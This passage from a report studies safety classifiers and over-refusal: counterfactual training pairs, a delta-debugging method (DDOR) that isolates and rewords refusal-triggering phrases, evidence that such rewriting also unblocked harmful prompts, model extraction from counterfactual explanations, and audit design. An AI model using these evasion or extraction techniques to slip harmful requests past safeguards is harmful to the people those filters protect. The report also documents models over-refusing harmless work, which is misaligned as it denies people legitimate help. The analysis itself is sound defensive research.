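The difference in the last column roughly measures sensitivity. If every prompt had exactly one counterpart, it would be the lowest possible share of pairs in which the model fully refused the unsafe prompt but not the safe one. GPT-4 has the largest difference, although Mistral without a safety prompt did best on safe prompts and Llama 2 with its original prompt did best on unsafe ones. XSTest doesn't report how many pairs each model got right.

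The models are old, and Meta dropped the Llama 2 system prompt after an early version of the paper and other critics pointed out the refusals. XSTest is still used, partly as training material. HaloGuard's training sources include about 21,000 records labelled as XSTest. The suite has only 450 prompts, so most of these records are presumably variants. A good XSTest score would therefore be weak evidence for HaloGuard.

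### How HaloGuard builds its pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* uses the method for training rather than testing, and on a large scale. It starts from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. The entry for a harmful subcategory lists the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests most likely to be confused with it. The entry on arson, for example, lists the word "accelerant" and requests to analyze fire-investigation reports.

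A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart in a single call, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt. Each pair should have three properties:

- Both prompts are about the same topic.
- The harmless prompt keeps the alarming vocabulary where possible.
- The intent is opposite, with a legitimate purpose in place of misuse.

The harmless prompt takes one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or clinical work. It must refer to real statutes, cases or incidents and must not ask for operational detail. A search-backed check corrected wrong references in about 3% of cases. The software that builds the dataset stops if any harmful subcategory lacks a harmless counterpart, but individual harmful prompts in the final data may still lack their own partners.

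Gardner and colleagues advised against automating this step, because a program that can edit a text so that its correct label changes must already be able to do the task. Language models have since become much better at this kind of editing, but the objection still applies to the cases they misjudge. HaloGuard's developers use a second model to check each prompt against the policy and rewrite any that deviate from it.

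Pairs also complicate the split between training and test data. If a model is trained on a harmful prompt and tested on its counterpart, it may do well or badly because it has memorized the topic. HaloGuard's developers therefore keep a prompt, its counterpart, and all their variants and translations in the same split. Removing duplicate texts wouldn't keep pairs together, because the two prompts in a pair are different strings.

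The final dataset has 1,259,451 prompts, of which 97% are for training:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The developers drew this dataset from a larger pool that contains 155,769 harmless counterparts, so the middle row also includes many harmless prompts they produced in other ways.

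In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompt in each pair, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Translating both sides of each pair into 46 languages reduced the problem, but the smaller model still blocked 68.5% of safe prompts in South Asian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group. The developers blame thin coverage of the South and Southeast Asian languages.

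### What the pairs contribute

On seven English benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 and the larger one 92.1. The best of the eight other open guard models scored 87.0. One table in the report gives the larger model a false positive rate of 3.5% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but another gives 4.7% and 7.7%, so it is unclear whether the extra size mainly reduced wrongful blocks or missed harm.

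None of these results isolates the effect of the pairs. HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its base model, its policy and the rest of its data, and the developers don't report results for a version trained without pairs. They also don't report how often the model classifies both members of a pair correctly, although their records include pair identifiers. If the smaller model's average benchmark error rates of 4.3% and 9.5% held on one-to-one pairs, it would classify both members correctly in between 86.2% and 90.5% of them. Matched pairs are probably harder than benchmark prompts, so the figure could well be lower.

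A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating them. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge replies on six yes-or-no criteria, training it separately for each. For every labelled reply, one language model wrote another reply to the same question that should get the opposite label. A second language model checked each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs that repeatedly failed. The team trained the judge on single replies and on choosing between paired replies, but tested it only on single replies.

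Adding the pairs raised the average F1 score from 87.9 to 90.4. The gains were smaller on the two criteria closest to safety filtering. The score rose from 89.4 to 91.3 for criminal content and from 88.6 to 89.6 for harmful or inappropriate content, though the second gain is within the variation between runs.

Even these gains may not all come from the contrast within pairs. The judge trained with pairs had nearly twice as many examples (2,684 against 1,400 for harmful content) and the same number of passes, so it also had more training steps. Zangooei and colleagues used one random seed per condition and had no control with an equal number of extra unpaired examples. Kaushik and colleagues included that control, so their older result on film reviews is cleaner evidence that pairs help.

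### The generator's habits

A classifier trained on pairs written by a language model may learn to recognise how that model writes harmless text. Human edits can be detectable too. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing that a review was revised didn't reveal its label, because some revisions turned praise into criticism and others turned criticism into praise. If one side of every pair comes from a different process, a classifier can use the traces of that process to predict the label.

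HaloGuard's developers took precautions against this by generating both prompts in one call, in the same style, and applying the same formatting and role-play wrappers to both. But the nine legitimate angles appear only on the harmless side by design. A classifier could learn that a scholarly or legal tone means "safe". It would then misjudge a harmful request in that tone or a bluntly worded harmless question.

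The pairs for small judges have a more obvious weakness. Zangooei and colleagues say the two replies share the same style and length, but their published example pairs a 33-word answer to a question about pickpocketing with a 48-word refusal. A judge can tell them apart by the refusal's stock phrases without assessing harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had found that such phrases mislead safety judges.

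Keeping the edits small doesn't fully solve the problem either. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits tend to produce simplistic changes. In some settings, their looser, machine-written rewrites of reviews improved sentiment classifiers more than human-written edits did. A better check would use pairs that people wrote independently after the classifier's training ended.

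### When the stated intent is false

People can also lie about their intent, which matters more when both requests in a pair have the same answer. Someone who wants to harm a person gains nothing by asking how to kill a Python process, because the answer is about software. But the instructions for resetting the password on "my laptop" and "my colleague's laptop" may be identical, so someone who wants to get into a colleague's laptop can get them by asking about "my laptop".

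In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues recognise this problem. They suggest that refusing some harmless requests about fiction may be worthwhile, because otherwise a user could get harmful content by claiming it was for a novel or a video game.

HaloGuard reduces the risk by keeping operational detail out of its harmless prompts. The two prompts in a pair then differ in the information requested as well as the stated purpose, so a false claim of scholarship should have little effect if the classifier relies on the information requested. If it relies on the scholarly framing instead, the claim may be enough to get a harmful prompt through. A pair in which only the harmful prompt has the scholarly framing can distinguish between these two explanations.

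When two requests differ only in the writer's purpose, a dishonest person can send the same text as an honest one. A classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart, so the operator has to choose between blocking some honest requests and allowing some harmful ones. Under HaloGuard's policy, the balance depends on the topic. The policy allows very little near chemical and biological weapons, and much more near drugs and fraud, where legitimate questions are common.

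## Recourse for people whose harmless text is blocked

However an operator balances the filter, it will sometimes block a harmless request. The person who sent it can reword the text, ask for a looser filter, or ask the operator to reconsider. Rewording is usually quickest, and software can do much of it.

### Finding the phrase that causes a refusal

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, present a program that rewords harmless prompts after a chatbot has refused them. It only needs to see the chatbot's replies. The program uses delta debugging, the software-testing technique mentioned earlier, to cut the prompt down to the part that causes the refusal:

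1. Divide the prompt into two blocks.
2. Remove one block and send the rest to the chatbot. If the chatbot still refuses, keep the shorter text and continue from there.
3. If removing any one block ends the refusal, divide the text into smaller blocks and try again.
4. Stop when no single remaining unit can go without ending the refusal.

The units are whole sentences until only one is left, then words. A small guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, classifies each reply as a refusal or not. Its labels matched the majority of three human experts on 394 of 400 replies.

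The question about killing a Python process is one of the paper's own examples, and the program traces the refusal to "kill". The paper doesn't list the intermediate steps, but on the toy filter the same algorithm needs six tests:

| Test | Text sent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | python process running in the background | allowed |
| 2 | How do I kill a | blocked |
| 3 | I kill a | blocked |
| 4 | kill a | blocked |
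| 5 | a | allowed |
| 6 | kill | blocked |

A language model then rewrites only the remaining phrase in the prompt. For example, it changes "kill" to "terminate", and the chatbot explains how to terminate a background process.

The phrase that the search finds can cause a refusal by itself, but changing it may not end the refusal, so it is not quite a minimal edit. For example, the question "How do I kill a job when kill and kill -9 both fail?" contains "kill" three times. One "kill" is enough to make the toy filter block a text, so the search returns only one of them. Replacing that one lowers the sum from 5.8 to 3.2, and the question stays blocked. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can contain several such phrases and that their program returns only one.

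### How often the rewording works

The team tested six language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on prompts that each model had refused. The prompts came from XSTest, the hand-written suite of safe prompts with alarming words, and from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 machine-written prompts that are supposed to look harmful without being so. For comparison, a language model also rewrote each prompt as a whole. These are averages over the six models:

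| Prompts | What the rewriter could change | Refusals repaired | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | only the phrase | 52.0% | 0.89 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | the whole prompt | 63.9% | 0.83 |
| XSTest | only the phrase | 86.4% | 0.80 |
| XSTest | the whole prompt | 82.8% | 0.79 |

A refusal counts as repaired if the model no longer refuses the reworded prompt. OR-Bench prompts average 18 words and XSTest prompts average 8, so an OR-Bench prompt has more room for a second phrase that triggers a refusal. Rewriting the whole prompt can remove all such phrases, but it also changes words that had nothing to do with the refusal.

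The XSTest comparison probably used few prompts. The percentages could come from as few as 7 to 31 refused prompts per model, or 122 in total. If those are the real counts, rewording only the phrase repaired 102 refusals and rewriting the whole prompt repaired 98, a difference too small to show which method works better.

Finding the phrase took about 11 calls to the model per prompt on XSTest and 18 on OR-Bench. A program can easily make that many calls, but few people would send 18 versions of a question by hand.

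Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on Aider, a coding assistant, running on GPT-5-mini. They generated 482 harmless software-engineering requests that contained phrases known to cause refusals. Aider refused 191 of them (40%), but answered 121 of those (63%) after the phrase was reworded. Because the team built the requests around known triggers, the 40% refusal rate doesn't show how often Aider refuses ordinary work.

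These experiments all concern a model's own refusals, not the verdicts of a separate filter. The same search should be simpler to run on a guard model, which returns a verdict directly, but the repair rates may not carry over. Guard models do flag harmless text. When the team had Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B judge prompts instead of replies, the model labelled 75% of 102 harmless prompts unsafe, although the sample came from collections full of alarming requests.

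### Whether harmful requests stay refused

Zhou and colleagues say that harmful requests stay harmful after their method rewords them, so models will still refuse them. None of their experiments tests this by rewording requests known to be harmful. The argument is also weak because it assumes that a model refuses a harmful request because of its meaning, while the method exists because models sometimes refuse because of particular words. If a reworded harmful request keeps its meaning and the model answers it, the edit is an evasion.

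Some of the prompts in the repair test were probably harmful. In a separate experiment, three experts labelled 300 prompts, half from OR-Bench-Hard, which is supposed to contain harmless prompts, and half from OR-Bench's set of toxic prompts. OR-Bench's filter had passed 28% of the prompts they judged harmful as safe. The published rates imply that this was 56 of 198 prompts, all from OR-Bench-Hard, so the experts judged 37% of the 150 prompts from that set to be harmful.

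The team's filter, which averages harm scores from two language models, passed only one of the harmful prompts (0.5%). The team used it to screen the test prompts they generated, but the paper doesn't describe screening the OR-Bench prompts before the repair test. The 52% repair rate may therefore include harmful prompts, some still harmful after rewording and some made harmless by it, as well as harmless prompts that had been wrongly blocked.

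Whole-prompt rewriting also seems to have unblocked some harmful prompts. For three models, it repaired more than 72% of refusals. If 37% of the refused prompts were harmful, only 63% were harmless, so at least 9 in every 100 refused prompts must have been harmful ones that the model accepted after rewriting. The harmful share was probably higher than 37%, since models presumably refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. The Aider result is better evidence that harmless requests can be unblocked, because its requests had passed the stricter filter.

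### Who should do the rewording

A user who can't change the model has to reword a blocked prompt, but a provider can release the prompt or retrain the model so that it stops making the mistake. If a provider can confirm that "How do I terminate a python process?" is harmless and means the same as the question it blocked, it has no good reason to keep blocking the original and can use the same check to release it. Suggesting the new wording only gives the user an extra step.

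Xue, Qi and colleagues tried retraining in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). They attribute mistaken refusals to training models on harmful requests paired with refusals. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains innocent wording, such as "create a video" and "can you help me", and the model learns to refuse that wording too. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused all of the harmless versions.

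The usual remedy is to add general harmless requests to the training data. With about 22,000 of those, the same model still refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems. When the researchers instead added 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones, it refused 1% of them. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, the refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, though some of the remaining refusals may have been correct.

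Retraining also made the model somewhat less safe. Averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, the share it didn't refuse rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. A provider has to weigh this loss of safety, which doesn't occur when one user rewords one question. But retraining helps everyone who would have used the same phrasing, including people who would have given up after the first refusal.

### Words that people don't want to replace

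A programmer can replace "kill" with "terminate" and keep the meaning, but some writers need the blocked word itself. Members of a marginalised group may deliberately use a word that others have used to insult them, as many people have done with "queer", a practice linguists call reclamation. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) note in *Recourse for Reclamation* that toxicity classifiers produce many false positives on identity terms, on African American English and on the mock insults some queer communities use among friends. A filter might also block a chatbot's answer to "What is queer theory?" No synonym would give these users what they want, so there may be no acceptable edit.

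Chien and colleagues let users change the filter instead of the text. Their chatbot showed replies with a toxicity score below 0.35 and blocked those scoring 0.7 or more for all users. For scores in between, it identified the phrases that had raised the score and asked whether the user wanted to see the reply. It then asked whether to filter similar replies in future. The operator kept control of the upper limit.

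The researchers compared this adjustable filter with one fixed at a threshold of 0.35 in a pilot study with 30 volunteers from Google DeepMind, 27 of whom passed an attention check. Each person talked with both versions of the chatbot about identity. Participants chose to see every hidden reply the chatbot offered, and 68% of the time they also changed the filter for later messages. The adjustable filter intervened 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 times for the fixed one. Usability scores were 66.8 out of 100 for the adjustable version and 58.9 for the fixed version.

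However, when participants had the new controls, they agreed less with the statement that they could modify the chatbot's responses. Chien and colleagues suggest that the controls raised expectations that the chatbot failed to meet. The pilot also provides little evidence about the people it was meant to help, since the volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI at a technology company and the researchers didn't collect demographic data.

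Participants described how they adapted when a filter gave them no options. One tried to work out which questions about identity would get past it. Another said that the many default replies about race and LGBT rights "made me mostly discuss class issues rather than other identity ...". In a log, the second participant would seem to have found an acceptable wording, though they had mostly changed the subject.

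Letting users set their own blocking thresholds is easiest to justify when the main risk is that they will read something offensive. It doesn't suit requests for dangerous instructions, because the harm would fall on other people.

Public posts reach many readers with different sensitivities, and these posts too can be changed on the reader's side. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents a browser extension that alters posts for individual readers. If someone recovering from an eating disorder asks it to obscure food, it will blur or repaint the plates in a friend's holiday photo and leave the people visible. It can also blur or rewrite text, and it marks whatever it changes. Participants in two user studies reported feeling safer and more in control. The writer doesn't have to reword anything, and other readers see the original post. But the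 extension is meant for lawful posts that distress particular people, so it can't replace a platform's decision about whether a post breaks the rules.

Many writers on social platforms replace words they expect a filter to catch, such as writing "unalive" instead of "kill" or "die", or change a letter or two. Regular readers learn the code, but newcomers may not understand it, and people who search for the ordinary word may never find the post. The substitution may also stop working. If people start using "unalive" in threats, the toy filter's developer has a reason to give it the same weight as "kill", and the filter would then again block a harmless post about suicide prevention that uses the word.

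People who use coded spelling also have to guess which words the filter blocks. As Chien and colleagues point out, platforms often remove posts without telling the user which policy applied. People therefore act on rumours about the filter, and some probably disguise words it would have allowed.

### Classification as a game with two moves

An operator could end the guesswork by telling people exactly which change would unblock their text. The main objection is that people with harmful requests would use the same information. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this conflict as a game. The operator moves first and publishes a classifier. Each person then decides whether to change their input from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so someone who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by getting accepted. They make the change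 only if

c(x, y) < 2

The operator knows this and chooses the classifier that will be most accurate about people's original inputs after they have responded.

In this game, a classifier works best if it relies on features that the wrong people can't change without serious effort or loss. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer could remove the link to get past a filter, but the message would then be useless to them. The toy filter does badly by this standard, because anyone can replace a single word with almost no effort or loss.

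The operator can also raise the filter's threshold to account for writers who add reassuring context to get accepted. Suppose the filter scores each request from 0 to 100 on how clearly it shows a legitimate purpose, and requests that start above 50 deserve an answer. Adding context takes effort, so writers will raise their scores by at most 20 points to get accepted. The operator therefore sets the threshold at 70. The writer of a harmful request that starts at 45 would need 25 more points and gives up, while the writer of an honest request that starts at 55 adds 15 and gets through.

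The filter is now perfectly accurate, but only because honest people do extra work. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of this cost the social burden:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1 ]

Here f(x′) = 1 means that the classifier accepts x′, and y = 1 means that the person deserves acceptance. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any accuracy an operator gains by anticipating gaming increases the social burden. They recommend choosing a threshold between the one set without considering gaming and the one that maximises accuracy.

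The burden can also fall unequally. If each point takes someone writing in a second language 0.2 units of effort instead of 0.1, the 15 points of context take 3 units. That is more than an answer is worth to them, so they give up even though their request deserved one. Milli and colleagues show that the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups grows as the operator becomes more accurate.

### Keeping the classifier secret

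Many operators try to prevent gaming by keeping their classifier secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks out and people can learn a lot about the classifier from its decisions. Later work found that secrecy can also make the classifier less accurate.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who can't see the classifier and estimate it from other people's results. In the example above, suppose that everyone concludes from friends' experiences that the bar is at 68, when it is actually at 70. They add just enough context to reach 68, because any more would seem like wasted effort. The filter then blocks every honest request that started between 50 and 70. If the bar had been published, all of them would have passed.

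Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error when people respond to their estimate − error when people respond to the real classifier

"Strategic Classification in the Dark" gives a condition under which keeping a classifier secret increases its errors, so publishing it is the better policy. Secrecy can also reduce errors, when people's wrong estimates of the classifier happen to cancel out some of the classifier's mistakes. In experiments with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. A newcomer to a social platform is in a similar position, with little idea of which words other users have learned to avoid.

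Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when the classifier keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who know only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each version counts γ times as much as the next newer one. In the worst case, the operator makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a published classifier, or ten times as many when γ = 0.9. In other settings, the factor is the number of different starting points that people can turn into the same input, which could be very large for text. These are worst-case results, and they assume that some fixed classifier would make no mistakes.

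These analyses don't show that companies should publish their guard models. They count a wrongful block and a missed harmful request as equally bad, but an operator worried about biological weapons may accept many wrongful blocks to avoid one miss. Ghalme and colleagues also assume that the designer has already made the classifier robust to gaming. A filter that reacts to single words isn't robust in this way, so publishing its weights would make evasion easy. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy may sometimes be necessary.

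### What an exact edit reveals

Telling one person about one edit discloses much less than publishing the classifier, but it can still disclose a surprising amount. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single exact counterfactual can reveal a whole linear model. The toy filter shows why. As calculated earlier, the shortest move that takes the programmer's question onto the decision boundary changes the word counts slightly:

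| Word | Change in count | Weight in the filter |
|---|---|---|
| kill | −0.1145 | +2.6 |
| process | +0.0088 | −0.2 |
| python | +0.0044 | −0.1 |

The shortest edit, measured in straight-line distance, moves the counts at right angles to the boundary, so the change in each count is proportional to its weight, with the sign reversed. Anyone who sees the edit can work out the relative weights. They can then work out the bias, because the edited counts lie exactly on the boundary. Only the overall scale of the weights and bias remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any verdict.

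How much an edit reveals about the filter depends heavily on how distance is measured. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest edit to the programmer's question changes only "kill" and reveals nothing about the other two words. Otto and colleagues show that for distances like this, one more query than the number of features is enough to recover the model, which means 4 queries for a filter with three words and 50,001 for one with 50,000. Recovering the model takes about twice as many queries if the edits go safely past the boundary instead of just reaching it.

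Practical advice about wording reveals less than either kind of edit, since nobody can use 0.89 of a word. Someone who learns that "stop" works where "kill" failed learns only that the difference between the two words' weights is large enough to cross the threshold. But people can ask many times, and the problem isn't limited to linear models. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used such explanations to build faithful copies of models trained on real data, even with few queries. Someone with a copy of a safety classifier could search for evasions on their own computer, where the operator wouldn't see the failed attempts.

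An operator can make its classifier harder to reconstruct by capping the number of different edits it ever discloses. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, study a bank that gives each rejected applicant one example of a profile it would accept, chosen from a set of at most k. Without a cap, someone could reconstruct the bank's whole policy by posing as many different applicants. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but a simple method that adds one example at a time gives the bank at least 63% of the maximum possible benefit.

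An example that benefits the bank may take the applicant more effort than necessary. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the extra effort is justified because it improves the applicant's finances. That argument fails for a harmless question, which needs no improvement. The cap could still be useful for text. A provider could publish a short list of wordings, such as "terminate a process", that work for common mistakes, and sending more prompts would reveal no further entries.

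### The duty to give reasons and hear appeals

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) usually requires a hosting service to give users a specific statement of reasons when it removes their post, makes it less visible or suspends their account. The statement must identify the law or term of service at issue, explain why the content violates it, disclose any use of automation and tell the user how to challenge the decision. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, whose senders would be especially likely to use the reasons to evade moderation.

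Article 20 requires online platforms to give users an internal system for complaining about such decisions. Complaints are free, and users have at least six months to make one. The platform must reverse wrong decisions, and it can't rely on automated systems alone to decide complaints. Small companies are mostly exempt.

Neither article requires a platform to disclose which words affected a classifier's score or which edit would have changed its decision. The platform's reasons must be specific enough for the user to contest the decision, which takes less information than evading the classifier. For example, a platform could tell a user that it removed a post under its rule against threats because of the sentence "I will kill him". The user can reply that the post was about a chess opponent without knowing how much the word "kill" affected the score.

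These rules apply to services that store or publish what users post. It is much less clear whether they help someone whose private prompt to a chatbot is blocked, so most of the recourse described below is up to providers.

### Alternatives to disclosing the edit

Naming the rule is the least revealing kind of explanation. A programmer who learns that the violence policy blocked the question will probably suspect the word "kill". The rule's name helps less when the model reacted to an innocent phrase, such as "create a video" in the study by Xue and colleagues, which has no obvious connection to a fraud policy. Someone with a harmful request learns which topic to disguise, but not how close the text came to passing.

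*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) analyses this kind of partial disclosure. The operator announces a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one, and people respond according to how likely they think each is to be the real one. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) reports that a careful choice of set can let qualified people pass without revealing enough for others to game the system. In the model, everyone starts with the same beliefs about the classifier. A chatbot's users probably don't, since some have studied the filter for months and others have never heard of it.

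An appeal to a human reviewer reveals even less, since the person learns only the verdict on their own text. The reviewer can see that "kill" refers to a program, and the operator can use the ruling as a correct label when it retrains the classifier. However, appeals take up reviewers' time and people have to wait for an answer. In the earlier example, a guard model blocked 516 of 10,000 prompts, 426 of them harmless. At two minutes each, reviewing every block would take about 17 hours. If only one in twenty people appealed, it would take less than an hour, but most of the mistakes would go uncorrected. A next-day answer is also little use to someone whose program has frozen, although it may be soon enough for the author of a removed post.

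Vetted access can help when an honest and a dishonest person would send the same text, a problem that neither rewording nor an appeal can settle. People prove who they are and why they need the information, and the operator applies a looser filter to their account. In Hardt and colleagues' terms, this replaces a feature that is easy to fake, a claimed purpose, with one that is hard to fake, such as a verified job. The operator can also keep the filter secret.

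Requiring people to document who they are still imposes a social burden, which is heaviest for those without an institution behind them. A hospital pharmacist can prove their profession with a licence number, but someone who looks after a sick parent at home may have the same question about a dangerous dose and no credentials to show the operator.

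## How an audit should measure and report the margin

Appeals and vetted access help one person at a time. An operator who wants to know how easily edits flip a classifier's verdicts needs an audit, which tests many texts under fixed rules. The sample, the allowed edits, the search and the labellers can each change the result as much as the classifier can. The auditor should therefore choose all four before starting and report them with the result.

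### Sampling texts and fixing the edits

The auditor has several people label a set of texts under the written policy, without showing them the classifier's output. The auditor then puts the texts they disagree on in a separate group and runs the classifier on the rest.

Suppose 250 of these texts are harmful and the classifier blocks 200. The search for evasions can only use those 200, since the other 50 already pass, but the report has to mention the 50 as well. Otherwise, if a later version missed the 60 most easily flipped texts even without edits, it would look perfectly robust on the remaining 140, although it would be worse.

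A random sample of real traffic shows what users experience, but most of it may lie far from the threshold. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) argues that the most informative prompts are those a model handles correctly about half the time. Its method searches for such prompts, which helps compare models that all score close to 0% or 100% on a fixed test. But a flip rate measured on these prompts would be a poor estimate for ordinary traffic, because borderline cases are overrepresented. An audit can use both kinds of sample if it reports them separately.

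Next, the auditor writes down which edits count and how to measure them. For example, an edit may replace, insert or delete up to five words but must leave names and numbers alone, and its size is the number of words changed. Fixing this in advance prevents the auditor from choosing whichever measure gives the most striking result. Demirkiran and Ernstberger registered their main hypothesis before testing any guard on a reworded request. They also recorded a hash of each file of rewrites, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They disclosed that they added Swahili, Amharic and a group of small guards later.

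### Searching with a stated budget

The budget is the number of times the search may run the classifier on versions of one text. A search with a larger budget tends to find more flips, so a flip rate reported without the budget is hard to interpret. The search by Wang and colleagues stops when it uses up the budget or finds nothing new for a set number of rounds in a row. An auditor who uses similar stopping rules should record which one ended each failed search.

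The auditor also has to rerun each edit that flips the classifier, because a search that tries hundreds of edits may pick one that passed only because of noise in the classifier. Wang and colleagues run every prompt 40 times. If the true pass rate is 50%, an estimate from 40 runs usually falls within about 15 percentage points of it, which is precise enough to tell whether an edit passes reliably or passed by chance.

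### Having people check the edited texts

People then judge whether each edited text is still harmful and whether it meets the plausibility rule. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, one person read 580 machine-checked rewrites, rejected none and repaired one. A search for flips will probably produce many more bad edits, because removing the harm from a text is one of the easiest ways to get a good classifier to allow it.

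If the labellers reject the shortest edit, a slightly longer one may still flip the verdict and leave the text harmful. The search should therefore save several candidates for each text and resume if the labellers reject them all. An auditor who stopped at the first rejection would undercount evasions.

### Reporting each kind of error separately

Evasions, false alarms and relief start from different groups of texts, so each needs its own rate:

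- Evasions as a share of the harmful texts that the classifier blocked
- False alarms as a share of the harmless texts that it allowed
- Relief as a share of the harmless texts that it blocked

The report should also give the share of matched pairs in which the classifier labels both texts correctly. Otherwise, a filter that blocks everything would appear to have no evasions and no false alarms.

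The change in overall error rates can't replace these figures, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated requests into Swahili, the guard AgentDoG changed 9.3% of its verdicts, but its rate of blocking safe steps fell by only 0.9 percentage points and it still caught every unsafe step. The published rates imply that it began allowing 61 safe steps and began blocking 53 others, so the 114 flips produced a net change of only 8.

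### Why targeted edits need a baseline of equal length

Some auditors also try to find out what a classifier reacts to. They might add a profession to each request and conclude from the flips that the classifier treats nurses differently. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the flips alone don't support that conclusion: adding or swapping a word changes the wording as well as the fact it expresses, and the classifier may be reacting to the wording.

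They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter and swapped every gendered word. They also had a language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase one sentence of each question, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap had. These are the shares of answers that changed:

| Model | Gender swap | Paraphrase of equal length | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
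| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

For the smaller model, the difference is about seven questions out of 919. Nearly as many answers changed when the patient's gender stayed the same, so the 14.9% alone could mislead a reader into calling the model biased. The larger model changed fewer answers overall, but its difference was statistically significant, so it may react to gender itself. The effect is only 1.4 percentage points.

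The p-values come from a bootstrap test, which draws 10,000 random samples of 919 questions, with replacement, from the original 919 and keeps each question's two results together. The p-value is the share of samples in which the gender swap flipped no more answers than the paraphrase did. A high p-value doesn't prove that gender has no effect, because the effect may be too small to detect with 919 questions.

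The paraphrases have to match the length of the edit because longer rewordings flip more verdicts. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues asked a model whether patients could manage their condition at home. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. The choice of baseline also changed the apparent effect of colourful language, such as exclamations and words like "really". Colourful language increased the flip rate by 26 points compared with adding one irrelevant sentence, but by 17 points compared with paraphrases of equal length. For a larger model, the same change of baseline reduced the increase from 10 points to 2.

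The noise floor, the variation across repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, is too low a threshold for the same reason. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model across two models, and 14 exceeded this noise. Twelve of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that larger paraphrases flipped more verdicts for only two of their guards. One likely reason is that the reworded request was only part of what each guard read. Matching the paraphrase's length to the targeted edit's is still a sensible precaution and takes little extra work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If all failed, they used the closest paraphrase that changed fewer tokens than the targeted edit.

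Paraphrases that change the meaning can hide a targeted edit's real effect. They can flip verdicts for good reason, which raises the baseline flip rate that the targeted edit has to exceed. Auditors should therefore check the paraphrases as strictly as the targeted edits.

An audit also needs a control that should produce a large effect, to show that the test can detect one. Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words again but asked "Is this patient male?" The answer changed for 87% of patients with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one. For a safety classifier, the equivalent control is an edit that clearly removes the harm. If that edit flips no more verdicts than a paraphrase does, either the classifier or the test is faulty.

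If a harmful text reliably passes after a two-word edit, the classifier is wrong whatever caused the flip, so an auditor searching for the smallest evasion can prove the error without a baseline of ordinary paraphrases. The baseline becomes necessary when the auditor explains the flip, for instance by attributing it to a particular word or claim. An auditor comparing a search with ordinary paraphrasing also has to give both the same number of attempts, since any method finds more flips with more attempts.

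### When the flip rate hides a change in score

A flip rate counts only the scores that cross the threshold. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the scores themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the classifier's probabilities for its possible answers before the edit, Q the probabilities after it, and M the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD = ½ · Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

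where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing and at most 1. Two examples show how it can disagree with the flip rate:

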